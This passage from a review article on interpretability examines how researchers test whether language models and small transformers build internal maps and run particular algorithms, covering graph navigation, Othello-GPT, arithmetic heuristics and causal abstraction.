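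When the walk was at the start of a model's own reply, the models could usually continue it with a legal step. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to answer after a few intervening tokens, they often failed, although their representations were just as map-like. An n-gram predictor using counts from the prompt would also succeed in the first case, so success there does not show that the models used the map.

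A harder task required the models to infer a rule from examples, such as "replace each word with the one two rows below it". The open models reached about 40% on four-by-four grids, barely better than guessing. The rule applies to only eight words, and the prompt gave six examples, which used 12 of the 16 words. The question used another, so guessing among the remaining three would be right a third of the time.

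Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that a probe can read them but the model does not use them. They did not edit the representations to test this directly. The map-like shape might be a by-product of attention. Neighbouring nodes often occur close together in a walk, so mixing each word's vector with those of recent words would make the vectors of neighbouring nodes more similar.

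GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out long reasoning, did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt instead stated each word's coordinates, the Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly, so they could infer and apply the rule but had difficulty reconstructing the grid from the walk.

### Links that the prompt states

The evidence that language models use a graph is stronger when the prompt states its links. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studied 11 open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The prompts gave two relationships, for example that Alice's daughter is Beth and Beth's daughter is Carol. The larger models could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

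The researchers recorded the models' activations on a second prompt about Daisy, her daughter Eve and Eve's daughter Fiona. In every layer, they replaced the activations at the first mention of Beth with those for Eve. The models answered as if Eve had taken Beth's place, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. Neither prompt describes that family, so the models cannot simply have repeated the answers from either prompt.

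This suggests that the models represent a name and its place in the graph separately. Qin and colleagues propose that the two add together:

$$\mathbf{a}(n,s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{role}}(s)$$

Here $n$ is the name and $s$ is its place. Subtracting the activations for the same name in two places cancels the name and leaves a vector for the change of place. When the researchers applied this vector to two people in a new prompt, the models usually answered as if those people had swapped places.

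Another edit tested whether the models store separate links or give each person a position in a shared set of coordinates. The researchers took a second prompt in which Beth is Alice's mother, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They copied only its activations for the statement that Carol is Beth's daughter into the original prompt, where Carol is Alice's granddaughter. If those activations had encoded Carol's position relative to Alice, the models should have answered "sister". They generally still answered "granddaughter", so they must have combined the links when asked. In some cases, mostly in family trees, the answers shifted towards the second prompt.

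These language models therefore work differently from the taxi model, which updates its position after every move. The edits are more informative than the all-layer patches in GPT-OSS-20B because they changed one part of the graph and produced new answers that the researchers had predicted. They are good evidence that language models can form a usable map from a prompt. But each prompt had only two links, so the experiments do not show how a model would navigate a larger graph with many possible routes.

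### Search in writing and in code

Models can also search a graph in their written reasoning. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Gemini-2.5-Flash regularly wrote out breadth-first searches step by step when asked to compare distances in a maze. Claude-Haiku-4.5 was given five-by-five mazes as lists of connections. It solved none when asked only for a route, but 78% when also told to reason first.

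Gemini solved 86% of these mazes from a list of connections but only 34% from a drawing made of characters. The study concludes that models depend on a particular format instead of building a general spatial map. However, spatial ability may not explain the whole gap. Gemini and GPT-5-mini both scored 30% to 38% on five-by-five drawings under all three types of prompt, and 14% to 16% on seven-by-seven ones, so something in the drawings or the scoring could have limited both models. An answer counted only if it exactly matched one reference route, although the mazes could have several valid routes.

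The study also reports that models treat repeated questions as new ones. Gemini and GPT-5-mini usually worked out the answer again, but Claude-Haiku-4.5 sometimes wrote that it was reusing its earlier analysis. The prompt asked for a rationale each time, so recalculating an answer does not show that a model has no map.

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) grouped the activations of Microsoft's Phi-4 model as it solved problems, including graph navigation and the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. They labelled each group by the text the model was writing at the time and extracted a vector for it. Adding the vector for choosing the nearest city made the model use that step more often, and some vectors also influenced its reasoning on other tasks. This is evidence that models have reusable internal triggers for steps in an algorithm,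 but it does not show how a model works out which city is nearest.

A language model can also write a program to do the search. In *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts* (2025), a model that wrote code gave the exact length of the shortest path in every test on random 50-node graphs. A model that explored the graph through a series of tool calls made more errors as the paths grew longer. Low scores from models without code therefore do not show the limit of what language models can do, and stronger models have appeared since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

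## What it takes to show that a model runs a given algorithm

Removing the compass from the taxi model stopped it from heading for its goal, so the model uses that direction. A move-toward-goal rule would need it, but so might a search that tries the most promising streets first. To get from a successful edit to a named algorithm, researchers need several premises:

1. When they edit a variable, the output changes as the algorithm predicts.
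2. The edit acts through the path that the model uses in normal runs.
3. The model computes the variable, and gets from it to the output, by the algorithm's steps.
4. No rival algorithm fits the same results.
5. The match continues on inputs outside the experiment.

An experiment can establish the first of these directly, but any of the others can fail even when every edit succeeds.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

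In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs trapped between it and another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips something. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that Kenneth Li and others trained on lists of random legal moves, without showing it a board. Using nonlinear probes, they could read the board from its activations. When they edited the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board, even if no real game could have reached it.

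Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler representation of the board. Linear probes that labelled each square black, white or empty were right about 75% of the time. Probes that instead labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's reached 99.6%. Adding these probes' directions to the activations changed which player a disc belonged to in the model's representation. Over 1,000 test positions, the researchers counted as errors any illegal moves among the top predictions and any legal moves missing from them. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without an edit to 0.10 with one.

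The obvious algorithm for predicting legal Othello moves keeps a board, updates it after each move and then lists the legal moves. Othello-GPT cannot do this for a whole game, because a layer can use only what earlier layers computed at previous moves. Each update would therefore need its own layer, and a game can have up to 60 moves, more than the model has layers. Editing the model's board representation shows that the model uses it, but not how the model computes it.

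The model does not always seem to rely on the whole board either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. They suggest that simpler circuits are enough when few squares are empty. Edits to the board still worked this late in the game, so a successful edit does not show that the model computes its answer only from the edited variable.

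### Many local rules

In 2024, another team traced parts of the calculation and concluded that Othello-GPT probably computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. For example, when a player has moved at A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule gives the wrong result if B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then correct the mistake.

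The team also found 610 neurons that detected, almost without error, patterns of discs that made a particular move legal. Switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of that move by only 1.5% on average. Switching them off in the last layer raised it by 15%, so those neurons lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps to even out the probabilities. The team could not rule out that the model also has a single compact algorithm.

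As with breadth-first search, one short instruction can produce many local steps. Othello has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, but they all follow from one instruction: from an empty square, look in each of eight directions for a line of opposing discs that ends in one of your own. A transformer has to check many squares at once, so even a compact algorithm would look like many separate checks inside it. If the neurons apply the same test at every square, they carry out that instruction in parallel. The rule about A4 fits this reading less well, because an exact algorithm would not need a step that is often wrong.

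### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion about four pretrained language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find which parts affected the answers. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the 16 later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

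Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Combining a few such patterns can give an exact answer. If a second neuron raises the scores of numbers below 165 and a third raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. The account explained the model's mistakes less well. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, although the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker.

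Other researchers had found that models fine-tuned on addition represent numbers with periodic features, which repeat at regular intervals. Nikankin and colleagues consider this part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts overlap, since "the first number is even" is a periodic feature. Nikankin and colleagues defined the patterns, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognise. Their models read a number such as 226 as one token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to column addition.

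### One board, two sets of rules

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of Othello and modified versions of it. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. In another, a move removes the trapped discs from the board, and is legal next to any of the player's own discs. Directions that probes had learned from ordinary Othello worked almost as well for editing the model's representation of the board in either variant as directions learned from that variant.

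This is good evidence that the model reuses one representation of the board. But it also means an edit can work equally well under different update rules, so a successful edit cannot show which rules produced the board. Each model had also trained on both of its games, so the transfer does not test it on an unknown game.

Chawla and colleagues also studied move sequences that are legal in two games but lead to different boards. For ordinary Othello and the first variant, they found a small circuit in layers 4 and 5 that determines which rules the model follows. Of the probability the model assigned to moves legal in only one of the two games, a share of 0.48 went to ordinary Othello's moves. Steering the circuit raised this share to 0.68 or lowered it to 0.01.

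Removing the circuit slightly lowered the total probability of legal moves, from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.0001 to 0.0115. An average over ordinary positions would hide most of the circuit's effect, because the two games usually allow the same moves.

### When a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain it with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm uses two intermediate variables:

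$$B_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad B_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

The brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. A small network can solve the same task for inputs of 0 and 1. Its first layer has two units for each pair, which together give the size of the difference:

$$d_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network computes a second difference, $d_2$, from $x_3$ and $x_4$ in the same way, and outputs "yes" if $|d_1 - d_2| = 0$. Under the proposed translation, $B_1$ is 1 when both units in the first pair are zero, and $B_2$ is 1 when both units in the second pair are zero.

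To test whether the network implements the algorithm, a researcher runs the network on $(0,0,1,1)$, where both pairs match and the output is "yes". The researcher then replaces the first pair of units with their values from a run on $(0,1,0,0)$. This makes $d_1 = 1$ while $d_2$ stays at 0, so the network gives "no". In the algorithm, the same swap changes $B_1$ from 1 to 0 and leaves $B_2$ at 1, which also gives "no". The network implements the algorithm if their outputs match after every such swap, including swaps of both variables at once.

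In general, let $i$ be an edit to the network $L$, $\omega(i)$ the corresponding edit to the algorithm $H$, and $\tau$ the translation from network states to the algorithm's variables. The requirement is

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Editing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding edit to the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition alone does not determine where in the network each variable is. A stricter version assigns each variable its own set of neurons.

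Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate neurons. In a network that had learned the two-pairs task, researchers found the algorithm only after rotating a layer's activations, which amounts to choosing new axes. Researchers usually train a map like this rotation to make as many swaps as possible succeed. Brinkmann and colleagues ran a similar test when they made swaps between trees, but they didn't use a learned map.

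### Any network, any algorithm

A flexible enough map can make every swap succeed regardless of what the network does. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task. They assume that the possible inputs form a countable set, every layer keeps all the information about the input, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

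Roughly, the proof works because the activations still identify the input. An unrestricted map can therefore compute the answer that the algorithm would give after a swap, and produce activations that make the network give the same answer. The map itself performs the algorithm's computation, much as a powerful probe can compute a variable that the network never computed.

The experiments also included networks that could not do the task, which the theorem did not cover. With nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched untrained language models to an algorithm for identifying which of two people received an object. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's progress.

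### Several algorithms in one small network

Even without such flexible maps, more than one algorithm can fit the same model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built in several ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

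The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every possible circuit. They found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping internal values. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

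XOR has only four possible inputs, so researchers had very few cases for telling one explanation from another. Training networks to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. A map with thousands of start–goal pairs also gives researchers many more cases, but more data does not guarantee a unique explanation. Larger networks allowed more explanations, and the last layers of a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

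### When a linear map misleads

One reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, on the assumption that networks store variables as directions. This rules out the most extreme cases, but it also misses any variable that a network stores nonlinearly. Linear maps can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* when they looked for the "carry the one" step in Llama-3.1-8B's two-digit addition.

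A plain rotation could not find the carry step, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. Using this map to swap in a value from a sum with no carry could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as the school method predicts. The map used two dimensions of the residual stream. One direction within them separated sums with a carry from those without, and another changed the tens digit of the answer. The map linked these directions, so a difference along the first produced a shift along the second.

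Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needs them to add, though other parts of the model may have compensated. The same carry signal could also change answers by amounts other than 10, which are unrelated to carrying. The successful swaps therefore showed that researchers could control the answer, but not that the model normally computes it that way. The model may still have a carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form.

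This problem is broader than the patching illusion in GPT-2, because both directions may be active in normal runs. An edit can then produce activations that look ordinary, so checking for unusual ones may not reveal the problem.

### Does the explanation predict new cases?

Geiger and colleagues accept that a very complex map can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that such a map always explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases. If a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows.

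The nonlinear maps often fail this kind of test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of people's names and tested it on another, it did poorly on the new names. We would expect this failure from a map that fitted the training examples without finding the model's own variables.

Méloux and colleagues discuss another reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control a model. For example, a complete lookup table and a distance rule may be equally useful as long as the map never changes.

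### Four tests for navigation

The first test uses graphs on which the candidate algorithms choose different moves. For example, a researcher could build a junction with four exits. An n-gram predictor should choose the exit that the training routes usually took, and a straight-line rule should choose the one that leads to a dead end beside the goal. A heuristic that prefers well-connected streets should choose the exit with the most onward streets, and a search should choose the only exit that leads to the goal. A complete lookup table would choose the same exit as the search until the map changed.

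A proposed algorithm should also predict the model's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues' model and the spectral procedure were both nearly always right, but they could have failed on entirely different graphs. If a model and a proposed algorithm make the same wrong moves, that is much stronger evidence than similar accuracy.

Researchers can also write the extracted rule as a program, run it in place of the model and compare the two move by move. This shows whether the rule is complete. The circuit tests on arithmetic were weaker, because the model's own neurons kept running and might have been computing more than their labels described.

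Finally, an edit designed using some maps should have the predicted effect on others. Otherwise, it may fit only the examples used to find it. If a model was trained on one map, researchers can instead test the edit on places they left out when designing it.

The table applies these tests to the navigation studies with the most detailed proposals:

| Study and proposal | Separates rivals | Predicts errors | Rule replaces model | Edits work on new maps |
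|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khona and colleagues: nearest-to-goal rule | Partly | No | Mostly | No |
| Beckmann and colleagues: position and compass | No | Yes, for illegal moves | No | No |
| Brinkmann and colleagues: backward chaining | Partly | No | No | Yes, up to five links |
| Saparov and colleagues: merging reachable sets | Yes, from simple heuristics | Partly | No | Partly |
| Cohen and colleagues: spectral distances | No | Partly | Partly | No |
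| Spies and colleagues: maze connections | No | No | No | Partly |

Khona and colleagues came closest to replacing a model with a rule. Most of the rule's routes matched the model's exactly, but the held-out pairs could not rule out a compressed table. Beckmann and colleagues traced most illegal turns to errors of position. Saparov and colleagues used test graphs that defeat simple heuristics, but their edits showed which attention weights mattered without producing a new, predicted route. Spies and colleagues' edits often failed, and they tested whether the solver uses its map rather than which algorithm it runs on that map.

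Backward chaining has the strongest evidence from edits, and the tests it still lacks look feasible. A program could climb from the goal as far as the model's layers allow, add the partial routes stored at other positions, and then apply the last two layers' heuristic of favouring well-connected neighbours. If the model works this way, its mistakes on trees too deep for the climb and the partial routes together should favour the better-connected branch. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the branches, the proposed procedure is incomplete.
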